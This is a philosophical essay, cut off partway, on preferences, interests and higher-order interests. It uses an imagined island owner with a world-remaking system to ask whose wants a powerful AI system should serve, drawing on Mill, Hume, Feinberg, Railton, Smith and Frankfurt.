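# Personal preferences and higher-order interests in choosing the values a powerful system should serve

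## Preferences, interests and the choice of whose values a powerful system serves

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. A person has an interest in something when they gain or lose by how it turns out. People usually prefer what is in their interest, but a smoker may prefer to have another cigarette even though she has an interest in keeping her lungs healthy. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether preferences or interests should count when one party acts on behalf of another, as a parent, a doctor or a government does. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up this question when they began to ask what an AI system should pursue for the people it affects, a problem they call value alignment.

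What a person wants depends a good deal on upbringing, temperament and luck. A cellist might have become a beekeeper if she had grown up in a different family. Philosophers call such wants contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise. Yet people who want very different things also seem to share some general interests, in staying alive, being free, and being able to form and change their aims. These are called higher-order interests because they concern the conditions for having, revising and pursuing aims, whatever those aims are. A powerful system is an AI, or an institution acting through one, that can shape many people's lives without their being able to stop it. With such a system, the choice between serving particular wants and serving general interests becomes pressing.

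### Preference, desire and interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it concerns what is better or worse, and comparative because it relates two items. It is subjective because it belongs to someone. For example, "Ada prefers silence to music" is a claim about Ada, not about whether silence is better. Logicians write A ≻ B when a person ranks A above B, A ~ B when she is indifferent, and A ≽ B when she ranks A at least as high as B.

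Economists usually assume two further properties. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Real people do not reliably satisfy either. Someone may have no answer when asked whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. A coffee drinker who faces a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, though she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Anyone who proposes to serve a person's preferences needs a ranking of the options, but the person may not have one for some of them.

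The definition allows any reason for the ranking. A preference can rest on taste, faith, spite or a false belief about the options.

A desire, unlike a preference, can have a single object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will typically make some, feel the urge to if she can't, enjoy the thought of it, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories identify desire with pleasure at the prospect, the thing's appearing good, the direction of attention, or a kind of learning from reward. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objects to the action-based theory with the case of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain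 way will make him double fault, and who may serve that way because of this belief. He does what he believes will produce a double fault, even though he doesn't want one. A person or machine that inferred his desires directly from his behaviour would get them wrong.

Interest is the most ambiguous of the three words, because English uses it in several senses. Being interested in something means that it holds one's attention. Having an interest in something means having a stake in it, which the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treats as the basic sense in *Harm and Self-Interest*. Something is in a person's interest when it promotes that person's interests taken as a group. A football fan with no money on a match may be passionately interested in the result, but on Feinberg's view he usually has no stake in it, because a loss would disappoint him without making him worse off. A person can also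 have a stake in something without being interested in it, as most people do with their own kidneys.

Satisfying someone's preferences is not the same as doing them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preference gives several reasons. Some preferences rest on misinformation, some defeat themselves, and many concern other people, justice or keeping up a tradition rather than the person who has them. It is hard to see how satisfying a preference of this last kind always improves the person's own life, especially if they never learn of it. Defenders of a preference-based view of welfare reply that preferences should be filtered so that only some count. The reply is reasonable, but somebody has to do the filtering, and if it is not the person concerned, the view faces the charge of paternalism it seemed to avoid.

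### Four people on an island

In a hypothetical case, Ada owns an island and has a system that can remake it. She tells the system to make the island as good a place as it can be. Ada loves silence, and to her a good place is a quiet one.

Three other people live there. Bo prays, and has vowed obedience to the head of his religious order. Cy climbs the sea cliffs and knows he may die doing it. Di plays the drums.

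If the system serves Ada's preference, the island falls silent. The drums, the chapel bell and the sung prayers stop, and so do Cy's hammering on the rock and the helicopter that comes for him when he falls. No one has to be treated cruelly for this to happen, and the system might build everyone a warmer house.

If the system instead serves what all four need to live by their own aims, it keeps them fed, safe from one another and free to come and go. It finds Di somewhere to drum where Ada can't hear, and keeps part of the island quiet for Ada. It leaves the cliffs open. It doesn't interfere with Bo's vow, but makes sure he can leave his order if he ever wants to. Ada gets less silence than she hoped for, which is a real loss to her, and the system still has to decide how much of the island stays quiet and who has to walk further.

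The residents differ in ways that complicate any simple answer. Cy's aim endangers his life, and life comes first on most lists of what everyone needs. Bo has used his freedom to give part of it to someone else. Di's pleasure directly affects other people, who can hear it. Ada's want is largely about how other people behave, and she has a claim the others lack because she owns the island. Ownership surely gives her some say over the ground, but it is much less clear that it gives her a say over whether Bo may sing.

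### The question and its four candidate answers

Should a powerful system serve one person's wants, everyone's wants combined, what people would want on reflection, or the conditions people need to want and pursue anything?

Serving one person's wants is the simplest option to describe, and on the island it means silence. This isn't necessarily sinister, since most tools, such as kettles, serve only their user and nobody objects. But Ada's instruction also affects three other people.

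A rule for combining everyone's wants can fail to give an answer, even though combining them sounds fairer. Suppose that one headland could hold a chapel, a climbing hut or a drum hall, and that Ada doesn't care which. Bo ranks them chapel, hut, hall. Cy ranks them hut, hall, chapel. Di ranks them hall, chapel, hut. In pairwise votes, the chapel beats the hut, the hut beats the hall, and the hall beats the chapel, each by two to one. The group's preferences form a circle even though each resident's ranking is consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. A system could break the circle by weighing how strongly each person feels, but it would then need a way to compare the strength of Bo's devotion with that of Di's love of drumming.

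One way to try to correct people's wants before counting them is to ask what they would want on reflection, after thinking calmly with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. Ada might relent once she understood what drumming means to Di, or she might understand completely and still hate the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there is no easy method for working out a person's considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. A system acting on considered preferences would therefore have to guess what they are.

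The remaining candidate is for the system to protect the conditions under which people can have wants and act on them, rather than serve particular wants. Ada, Bo, Cy and Di could each see some benefit to themselves in this. The difficulty is that someone has to specify the conditions and decide which gives way when they conflict. Cy's safety and his freedom, for example, conflict every time he goes out in the wind.

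Writers on AI have faced the same choice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system might align with: literal instructions, intentions, two sorts of preference, interests and moral values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether a system is aligned requires knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The island example fits this view, since the silencing system is very well aligned with Ada and badly aligned with Di, and there is no further fact about whether it is simply "aligned". *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, and not necessarily with justice. A system can therefore do exactly what its makers measured without settling whose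 wants they should have measured.

### Why power sharpens the question

People try to impose their tastes on one another all the time, but this usually does limited harm because others resist. Without the system, Ada would have to ask Di to stop, pay her, or take her to court. Di might refuse, or play at midnight out of annoyance. This resistance is tiresome for Ada, but it protects Di, and Ada learns something from it about how much the drums matter.

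In the introductory chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) wrote that the disposition to make one's own inclinations a rule for others is "hardly ever kept under restraint by anything but want of power". He was worried about majorities and public opinion, whose power he saw growing, and he hoped that a strong moral conviction could replace the missing restraint. With a system that can remake an island, Ada no longer lacks power, so any restraint has to come from her conscience or from the way the system's makers designed it.

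A century before Mill, David Hume reached the more disturbing conclusion that justice presupposes a rough equality of power. Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* discusses a controversial passage in which Hume imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist, or to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not strictly be under any restraint of justice towards them.

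Hume's view has an uncomfortable result if the residents are in the same position as his creatures. The silent island with its warm houses may well count as gentle usage. If Hume is right, Di can appeal to Ada's kindness but has no complaint of justice. Anyone who thinks Ada wrongs Di by taking away her drums must therefore reject Hume's condition and base Di's claim on something other than her ability to hit back. One obvious candidate is an interest that Di has whether or not she can defend it.

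A powerful system can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences, so a system meant to serve those preferences also helps produce them. The island system could leave the drums where they are and, through several years of suggestion and small inconveniences, lead Di to prefer quiet. Everyone's preferences would then be satisfied, including Ada's. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, described a similar effect without any machine, in which people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less. If we judge only by whether people have what they currently prefer, we will find nothing wrong in either case.

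### What is good for a person, what others owe them, and what to build

Three different questions are easy to confuse: what is good for a person, what others owe that person, and what a system should be built to do. Moving from "quiet is good for people" to "people should have quiet" and then to "the system should make the island quiet" treats them as one question.

Suppose Cy would live longer and more happily if he gave up climbing. That wouldn't by itself give anybody the right to stop him. Mill's principle is that a person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant for compelling him, though it is a good reason for arguing or pleading with him. People can also owe someone an action that isn't in his interest. If Ada has promised to hold Cy's rope on Sunday, she owes it to him to turn up, even if staying at home would be better for him. Gabriel gives a starker case, in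 which sacrificing an innocent scapegoat to avert violence could be in a society's collective interest and still be wrong.

Utilitarians hold that what we owe to people ultimately depends on what is good for them, added up over everyone. That thesis needs defending, and it doesn't make what we owe people the same question as what is good for them. Mill regarded utility as the ultimate appeal in ethics, provided that it rested on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", but he denied that a person's own good justifies others in forcing it on him. He made exceptions for children and, notoriously, for whole societies that he considered immature. Anyone who wrote his principle into a system would have to decide who counts as mature, and Mill's exclusion of whole societies shows how that decision can go wrong.

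What people owe one another doesn't settle what a system should do, either. Even if the other islanders owe Di somewhere to play, it doesn't follow that anyone should build a machine to enforce that obligation. The machine might misjudge what Di needs, a later owner might alter it, or it might be impossible to correct once it was running. People who disagree about what they owe Di would also have to live under it. Gabriel emphasizes this last problem. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them and could end in domination. He proposes that designers instead look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. This approach isn't neutral, since it assumes that people are free and equal, which not every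 tradition accepts, but it requires people to agree on much less than a complete morality.

The choice of values also depends partly on what engineers know how to build, whereas the question of what is good for Cy does not. Gabriel suggested in 2020 that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories based on maximising something. He suggested that it may be harder to get such a system to respect rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. This may not apply to systems that learn in other ways. But if it holds even in part, a designer who thinks that Di has a right to her drums can't assume that a system trained to maximise a reward will respect that right.

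The system may also need to consider interests other than those of the four residents. For example, the seabirds that nest on Cy's cliffs may have their own claim to some silence.

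## What makes something a person's interest, and why its content differs between people

Serving the other islanders' interests requires Ada's system to have an account of what those interests are. Suppose Di wants to drum, to have a cup of tea, and for her cousin on the mainland to win a council seat. She may not have an interest in all three, and her wants may not be a good guide to her interests.

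### Wants and ideals

Philosophers still discuss this problem using terms from the political theorist Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965). A concept is want-regarding if we can analyse it entirely in terms of the wants people happen to have. It is ideal-regarding if we must also refer to what would be best for people whatever they want, or to what they ought to want. Suppose someone claims that learning to read music would be in Di's interest. On a want-regarding view, this is true only if reading music would help Di get something she wants, such as a place in a band. On an ideal-regarding view, it could be true because musical understanding is good to have, even if Di never wants it.

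Barry's own definition of interest is want-regarding. As a first approximation, he held that an action or policy is in a man's interest if it increases his opportunities to get what he wants. A new rope satisfies one of Cy's wants, but money or a longer holiday gives him opportunities to satisfy many, including some that nobody else knows about. We can therefore often tell that a policy is in people's interest without knowing much about them. But the definition also covers mistaken wants. If a man wants a drug because he doesn't know it will ruin his liver, then by this definition making the drug easier to get is in his interest.

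Barry also thought that many people would accept in the abstract the want-regarding view that a state should consider only people's wants, but that far fewer would accept what this implies in every case.

### Which wants give a person a stake

Feinberg also ties interests to wants, but he doesn't think every want creates an interest. He admits that defining an interest as a stake is circular, since we would probably need to know what an interest is before we could know what it is to gain or lose. He keeps the definition because the word "stake", which literally means what a gambler risks in a bet, brings out the connection between interests and risk.

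A person has some interests whether or not she wants the thing in question. Health, which Feinberg calls a welfare interest, is one example. What he calls ulterior interests are interests in long-range goals that a person values at least partly for themselves, such as writing a book, raising a family, building a dream house or advancing a cause. She has a stake in these goals because she wants to achieve them, so if her wants changed, her interests would change too. This is the main reason that interests differ in content between people. Cy, unlike Di, has an interest in being able to reach the sea cliffs because he has built his life around climbing.

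Feinberg requires such a want to be stable and fairly deep-rooted. The person must also be able to reasonably hope that it will be fulfilled, and to influence whether it is by her own efforts. A sudden desire to go to the cinema isn't stable enough, and a daydream about being crowned king isn't a reasonable hope. The football fan's want doesn't qualify because he usually hasn't made his team's victory one of his own goals, however badly he wants it. His misery when they lose doesn't make it qualify, since every frustration would then count as a harm. Di's wish that her cousin win a council seat probably doesn't qualify either, unless she starts running the campaign.

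The requirement that a person be able to influence the outcome is harder to defend. A prisoner who has written a novel may be unable to help the friend who is trying to find a publisher for it, but she clearly stands to gain or lose from the result. Feinberg could reply that she has already put years of work into the book. That seems right, but it suggests that having an interest in a goal depends on how much of herself a person has invested in it, rather than on whether she can still affect it.

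He adds that most of our interests require that we ourselves bring something about, or that we be there to enjoy it. If my aim is to write an excellent book, someone else's excellent book doesn't achieve it. So a system that filled the island with flawless recordings of drumming would do little for Di's interest in being a drummer. Two people can therefore have different interests even when their aims sound identical. If Bo and Cy each want to build a house with their own hands, one house won't satisfy them both.

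Defenders of the ideal-regarding view think it is in a person's interest to have better taste, sharper judgment and more integrity, whether or not she wants them. Socrates and the Stoics went further and held that damage to one's character is the only real harm. Epictetus thought it redundant to punish a depraved criminal, because being depraved was punishment enough.

Feinberg tests this view with what he calls a contented moral defective, a man who is cold-hearted, mean, vulgar, greedy and vain, but happy and clever enough to profit from his dishonesty. Feinberg denies that it would be in this man's interest to become warm and generous. Thrift or diligence might help him get other things he wants, but generosity would not. Most of us wouldn't change places with him. Feinberg's explanation is that we already want to be decent people, so we would lose something by becoming like him, while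 he has no such desire to frustrate.

This doesn't excuse the man. Feinberg wants to keep being good separate from being well off, so that we can say someone is both evil and doing well. If we insisted that vice always hurts the vicious person, we would be talking as if a person's own advantage were the only kind of good.

The philosopher Stanley Benn drew the opposite lesson from the way we bring up children. Parents help a child get what he wants, but they also try to give him the right wants, and Benn held that doing so serves the child's interests. Feinberg replies that serving the child's interests isn't the only point of moral education. Parents also want the child to be good, and they try to give him a stake in his own character so that he can't be fully happy without a good one. Feinberg accepts the awkward consequence that corrupting a young child who has not yet formed any wish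 to be good does the child no direct harm, as long as he can still pursue his interests effectively.

Feinberg's argument is more convincing for adults, who already have settled wants, than for small children, whose wants somebody has to help form. Parents can't work out from a child's existing wants which new ones to encourage. Ada's system would face the same difficulty if it began to influence the children born on the island.

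### Whether another person's good can be one's own interest

Barry accepted that people sometimes want others to have more opportunities, and that some give up their own to bring this about. He described these people as letting their principles override their interests. On this view, Jones would be acting against his own interest if he spent his last cent on the best doctor for his sick wife.

Feinberg thinks this misdescribes Jones. He compares several ways of being affected by what happens to someone else. A gambler who has bet $50,000 that a sick man will recover has a stake in the recovery, and may pay for the best nursing available, but only to win the bet. A passer-by who sees a driver knock down a stranger may be very upset and rush to help, but the driver hasn't harmed the passer-by. A loving husband, by contrast, wants his wife to be well for her own sake, so strongly and steadily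 that her well-being has become one of his own aims. Anything that harms her therefore harms him.

Feinberg suspects that writers such as Barry resist this conclusion because they don't want to call Jones selfish. He replies that pursuing one's own interests is selfish only when it is done wrongly at other people's expense. He adds that a parent who unfairly benefits his own children at the expense of his neighbour's is acting selfishly. Barry can't easily explain why, because on his view the parent's wish for his own children to do well isn't one of the parent's interests.

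One drawback of Feinberg's position is that if Jones promotes his own interest by spending everything on his wife, it is harder to say that he has made a sacrifice. Barrett (2025) discusses a general version of this difficulty in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, I meet a stranger on a train and come to want her illness to be cured. If she recovers years later and I never hear of it, few people would say that my life has gone better.

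Barrett's solution is that we want things for someone's sake. He writes a desire as D(A, x, s, t), meaning that agent A wants x to happen, with strength s, for the sake of t. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and the desire could be otherwise the same. Barrett proposes that something is good for me to the extent that I want it for my own sake. On this view, Jones can make a real sacrifice. The view also fits much of what Feinberg observed about love, since a husband usually wants his wife to recover for his own sake as well as hers.

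Barrett treats the difference as psychologically basic. That seems reasonable as philosophy, but the distinction would be hard to apply. A father may not know for whose sake he wants the prize, and an observer would find it even harder to tell.

If Feinberg is even partly right, some of our interests are in particular people. Two mothers may share an interest in the welfare of children, but each also has an interest in her own child that the other lacks.

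### What a person would want if fully informed

This leaves open how to treat wants based on mistakes. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the example of a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If getting whatever he wants is good for him, then eating the pie is good for him despite his allergy.

The usual remedy is to ask what the man would want if he knew all the facts and appreciated them vividly. This is the basic idea of a full-information account of a person's good. Philosophers have added requirements to it in stages, which Shemmer (2011) sets out in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The man should know about the alternatives as well as the pie, and he must be able to understand what he learns. He may also need to have experienced the options, since he can't learn from a description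 of a film how it would affect him. Finally, he must reason well about how to get what he wants.

By this point the informed man may have little in common with the actual one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self would love to spend the afternoon on a difficult problem, but it doesn't follow that this would be good for the labourer. Similarly, the philosopher James Griffin said that he might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but since he hasn't, serving it to him now would do him no favour.

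Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Railton imagines a version of any person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

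Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He can't tell that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids, would still want himself to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. So although Lonnie wants milk, he has what Railton calls an objective interest in clear fluids.

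The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis. He compares Lonnie-Plus to an expert who knows all the relevant physics and judges that there is a one in five chance of a certain rate of radioactive decay. The physical facts explain the expert's judgment, not the other way round.

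The account also helps explain why some people fare better than others. Railton introduces Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't, although both did what they wanted. On this account, the difference is that Tad's wants matched his interests better.

Because people and their surroundings differ, Railton sees no need to assume that everyone has the same objective interests, even in what is good for them for its own sake. On his view, people's interests can differ even when no one is making a mistake. He still expects similar people in similar situations to have similar interests.

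One difficulty Heathwood describes with advisers of this kind is that a person's better-informed self might despise him. Griffin's adviser might think that anyone with such a crude palate would be better off dead. We could stipulate that the adviser must want what is good for the person, but that would use the idea of a person's good to explain what a person's good is. Heathwood also thinks the simple theory can deal with the cherry pie without an adviser. Eating it may be good in itself for a man who badly wants it, but it is bad for him on balance because it will make him ill and frustrate many of his other desires.

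Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Lonnie's case looks easy because Lonnie wants to be healthy and the fluids are a means to that. Explaining what makes something good for a person in itself is harder. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. If we can't tell whether David's adviser would send him to the festival, David's good seems to rest on some personal desire that the theory hasn't explained. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind after all. And if he would love music only after becoming fully informed, the actual David may have no reason to care.

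The argument is less damaging than Zhuang suggests. Railton could say that facts about David's temperament and hearing make it true that he would take to music, even if no one ever finds this out. But the case does show how much David's interest depends on those facts. Full information lets his adviser know what music would be like for him, but the festival is worth attending because he is susceptible to music, and the information doesn't make him so.

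### Whether one adviser could judge every life

An adviser who knows about dehydration seems possible, but it is harder to imagine one who could compare all the lives a person might lead.

Rosati (1995) starts from choices like the one between a religious and a secular life, which Bo might once have faced. A member of a religious order may see a life without prayer as empty, while someone outside it may see a vow of obedience as a waste of freedom. We would like to compare the two lives without already belonging to one of them.

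Rosati doubts that anyone could occupy such a viewpoint. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing whether to develop her sympathies or stifle them. Normally, fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

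Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would learn about each life. The pseudonymous writer Gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser of the cellist who might have been a beekeeper only hears reports of the two lives, she may miss what can be learned only by living them. If she lives the cellist's life and then the beekeeper's, and remembers both, she experiences beekeeping as a former cellist, which isn't how the beekeeper would have experienced it. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each from inside it, and her judgments may conflict when her memories return.

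Sobel thinks this is more than a practical problem. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limitations such accounts idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The beekeeper values her quiet mornings as she does partly because she has never had a concert career to compare them with.

Rosati separately questions whether we should listen to the adviser. Loeb (1995) points out that full-information theories appeal to us partly because they tie a person's good to what could move her. But the adviser may care about things that don't move the actual person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has no sense of how much this hurts them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, and may then want the woman to be kinder. If the woman has no empathy, this may move her no more than a person who hates chocolate would be moved by learning that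 an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

Defenders of idealization have several replies. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of Rosati's argument by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If the tactless woman would like to be a better friend, her adviser's wishes connect with something she cares about. This reply doesn't work for a woman who has no such ideal. Rosati herself allowed that we can respect the informed viewpoint as long as it addresses the concerns that led us to seek it.

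Gwern argues that the objection about comparing lives requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that no moral system could meet that standard. He also reports two replies from academic theses. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as we do in ordinary life. Anton Tupa doubts that knowing what a life feels like is very important for evaluating it. If he is right, the adviser could judge a life from facts about it without having lived it. Tupa's reply is hard to accept for lives such as Di's, where much of the value lies in how the life feels.

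It may be better to ask less of the adviser. Norlin suggests that we could define full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Railton had already allowed that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one life would be best for that person. We could go further and say that some lives can't be ranked against one another. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* abandons the single viewpoint altogether. On its account, only how you feel about a life while you are leading it counts, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

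The objections don't apply to Lonnie's case, because he can appreciate clear fluids without becoming a different person. They are strongest for choices of vocation, faith and character, which give people's interests most of their particular content. So there might be no fact about whether Bo should have joined his order, even if a well-informed system knows that he should drink more water.

### Whether reflection would make everyone want the same things

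Even if we could solve these problems and give Ada, Bo, Cy and Di each a perfectly informed and rational adviser, the advisers might still disagree. This matters because proposals that would have a powerful AI act on what people would want after reflection, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, give clear guidance only where those wishes agree.

Railton observes that people who become more alike in their beliefs tend to become more alike in their desires, so there is some reason to expect information to reduce the differences in what people want. But information often leaves a choice open. Shemmer imagines an informed adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, so another adviser with the same facts might not have converted. The converted adviser wants his actual self to convert too, and the actual self finds this unreasonable.

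The philosopher Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. It has five steps.

1. If there is a reason for someone to do something, then she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational. Like Railton, Smith treats the rational self as an adviser to the actual one.
2. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation involves more than finding means to ends. She also tries to fit her desires into a more coherent and unified set, and this can give her new basic desires and remove old ones.
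3. When people argue about what there is reason to do, they are arguing about the same thing. If Ada meant only "a reason given what I started out wanting", and Di meant the same about herself, they could both be right and wouldn't be disagreeing.
4. So there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances.
5. Fully rational people would in fact come to agree, at least about a good deal.

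Smith supports the last step with evidence about moral argument. People change one another's minds by reasoning, and they have come to agree on some matters that once divided them, such as slavery. Where disagreement persists, we can often attribute it to bad reasoning or to someone having something to gain. He accepts that if the last step is false, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

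Much of the debate concerns imaginary people who seem rational yet want terrible or pointless things. In a 1999 essay on Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics, Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula, modelled on the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistake. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and he enjoys their suffering. His desires all serve a single aim, so they form the unified set that Smith's second step demands.

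Sharon Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for people whose values are strange but fully consistent, and her 2009 paper argues that they have reason to do what they want. Parfit invented one example, a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought it obvious that this man is irrational. Street replies that this seems obvious only because we haven't imagined him properly. We picture an ordinary person with a gap in his concerns, and assume that he will regret his choices or is confused about what Tuesdays are like. If we imagine someone whose attitudes really are coherent, he seems more like an alien than a person making a mistake. Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on what she values, and that making everyone's values coherent would not make them the same.

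Railton's paper takes a milder example of the same kind from Hume, the "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can understand what justice is, agree that his own attitude is unjust, and ask why that should matter to him. Railton thinks the knave needn't be making any mistake in reasoning. He also warns that some people may by nature need rather unappetising things in order to flourish, and says it would be wishful thinking to rule this out. Harmless desires also cause difficulty. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always extinguish a desire like this.

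Smith could answer that Caligula isn't fully rational, because a person who deliberated correctly would see that other people's suffering matters. But this assumes that deliberating correctly includes caring about the right things, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. If it only means knowing the facts and making one's desires coherent, Caligula seems to deliberate correctly.

These examples show that facts and coherence don't rule out such characters. They don't show that anybody is like this, or that ordinary people would remain far apart if they reflected. Smith's evidence comes from human beings, who share a nature and a good deal of history, so it supports at most some agreement among human beings and gives little support to the claim that every possible rational agent would agree. The third step doesn't settle the matter either. Gibbard explains disagreement as a clash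 between the norms that people accept, so Ada and Di could disagree even if there were no fact on which all rational people would converge.

Even complete convergence wouldn't make people's lives alike, because Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances. If you prefer wine and I prefer beer, you have a reason to go to the wine bar and I don't, but we can both accept that anyone who prefers wine has that reason. Similarly, Ada's and Di's advisers might agree that people who love drumming should have somewhere to drum and people who love silence should have somewhere quiet, even though Ada still wants silence and Di still wants to drum.

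### Contingent, arbitrary and unimportant

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes subjectivists about well-being as thinking that a person's good rests on attitudes that are "rationally contingent", meaning that reason alone doesn't require anyone to have them. Such attitudes can seem arbitrary, and so like something a wise person would take less seriously. Smith similarly thought that if my reasons depended on whatever desires I happened to start with, they would rest on something arbitrary, and this would undermine their authority.

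But an attitude can easily be contingent without being arbitrary or unimportant. An attitude that could have been otherwise is arbitrary only if there is no reason to favour it over the alternatives, and unimportant only if little depends on it, for the person who holds it or anyone else.

Love is the clearest example. Suppose the cellist met her husband because she missed a train. If she had caught it, she would probably have loved someone else, who might have been just as kind and funny. When her husband falls ill, she looks after him because he is in pain, because he trusts her, and because they have spent twenty years together. The missed train explains how she came to have these reasons, but it gives her no reason to care for him less.

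She can readily admit that the other man would have deserved her love just as much, because her love for her husband never depended on his being the most lovable man available. It would be odd if she left him on discovering a better one. She also doesn't think that everyone else ought to love him as she does.

Contingency can be a better reason for doubt when someone makes a claim about how things are. If Bo learned that he believes in God only because his parents did, and would have believed something quite different if born elsewhere, he would have some reason to wonder whether his belief is true. Whether God exists doesn't depend on where Bo grew up, and his upbringing might have misled him. It is less clear that he should doubt his love of singing in the chapel with people he has known for years. Most religious lives contain both kinds of attitude, and the same discovery may give someone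 reason to doubt one but not the other.

David Enoch uses a similar contrast against full-information accounts, in a passage that Gwern quotes. We charge the battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Likewise, if a person's wants make things good for her, it isn't obvious why we should correct them first. Railton has an answer in the case of Lonnie, who is wrong about what milk will do to him and whose craving is a poor guide to facts about his own body. The cellist's love for her husband involves no obvious mistake of this kind.

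Attachments that a person might never have formed can still matter enormously to her. Bernard Williams argued that a person's deepest projects may be what gives her a reason to go on living. A system that discounted all such attachments would discount people's marriages, friendships and most of their work.

None of this gives one person's contingent wants authority over anyone else. Ada can say that silence matters to her without showing that every rational person would come to love it. But if she claims that a silent island would be better for everyone, she is also making a claim about Bo, Cy and Di, and her love of silence, however deep, isn't evidence that they would be better off with it.

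## Three kinds of higher-order interest

A system that has to serve people with different attachments needs to find something they have in common. Philosophers often look for this among "higher-order" desires and interests, but they use the term in three ways. A desire can be higher-order because it is about another desire, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. An interest can be higher-order because it is so general that people have it whatever else they want. An interest can also be higher-order because it takes precedence over other interests when people decide how to live together. Anyone who confuses these senses may mistake a very personal wish for something everyone shares.

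### Desires about desires

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires they act on.

Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. She has a second-order volition if she also wants that first-order desire to be her will.

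Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, so he has a second-order desire. But he doesn't want to take the drug, so he has no second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares several drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that he did so against his will. The wanton may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He may still reason well about how to get what he wants. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

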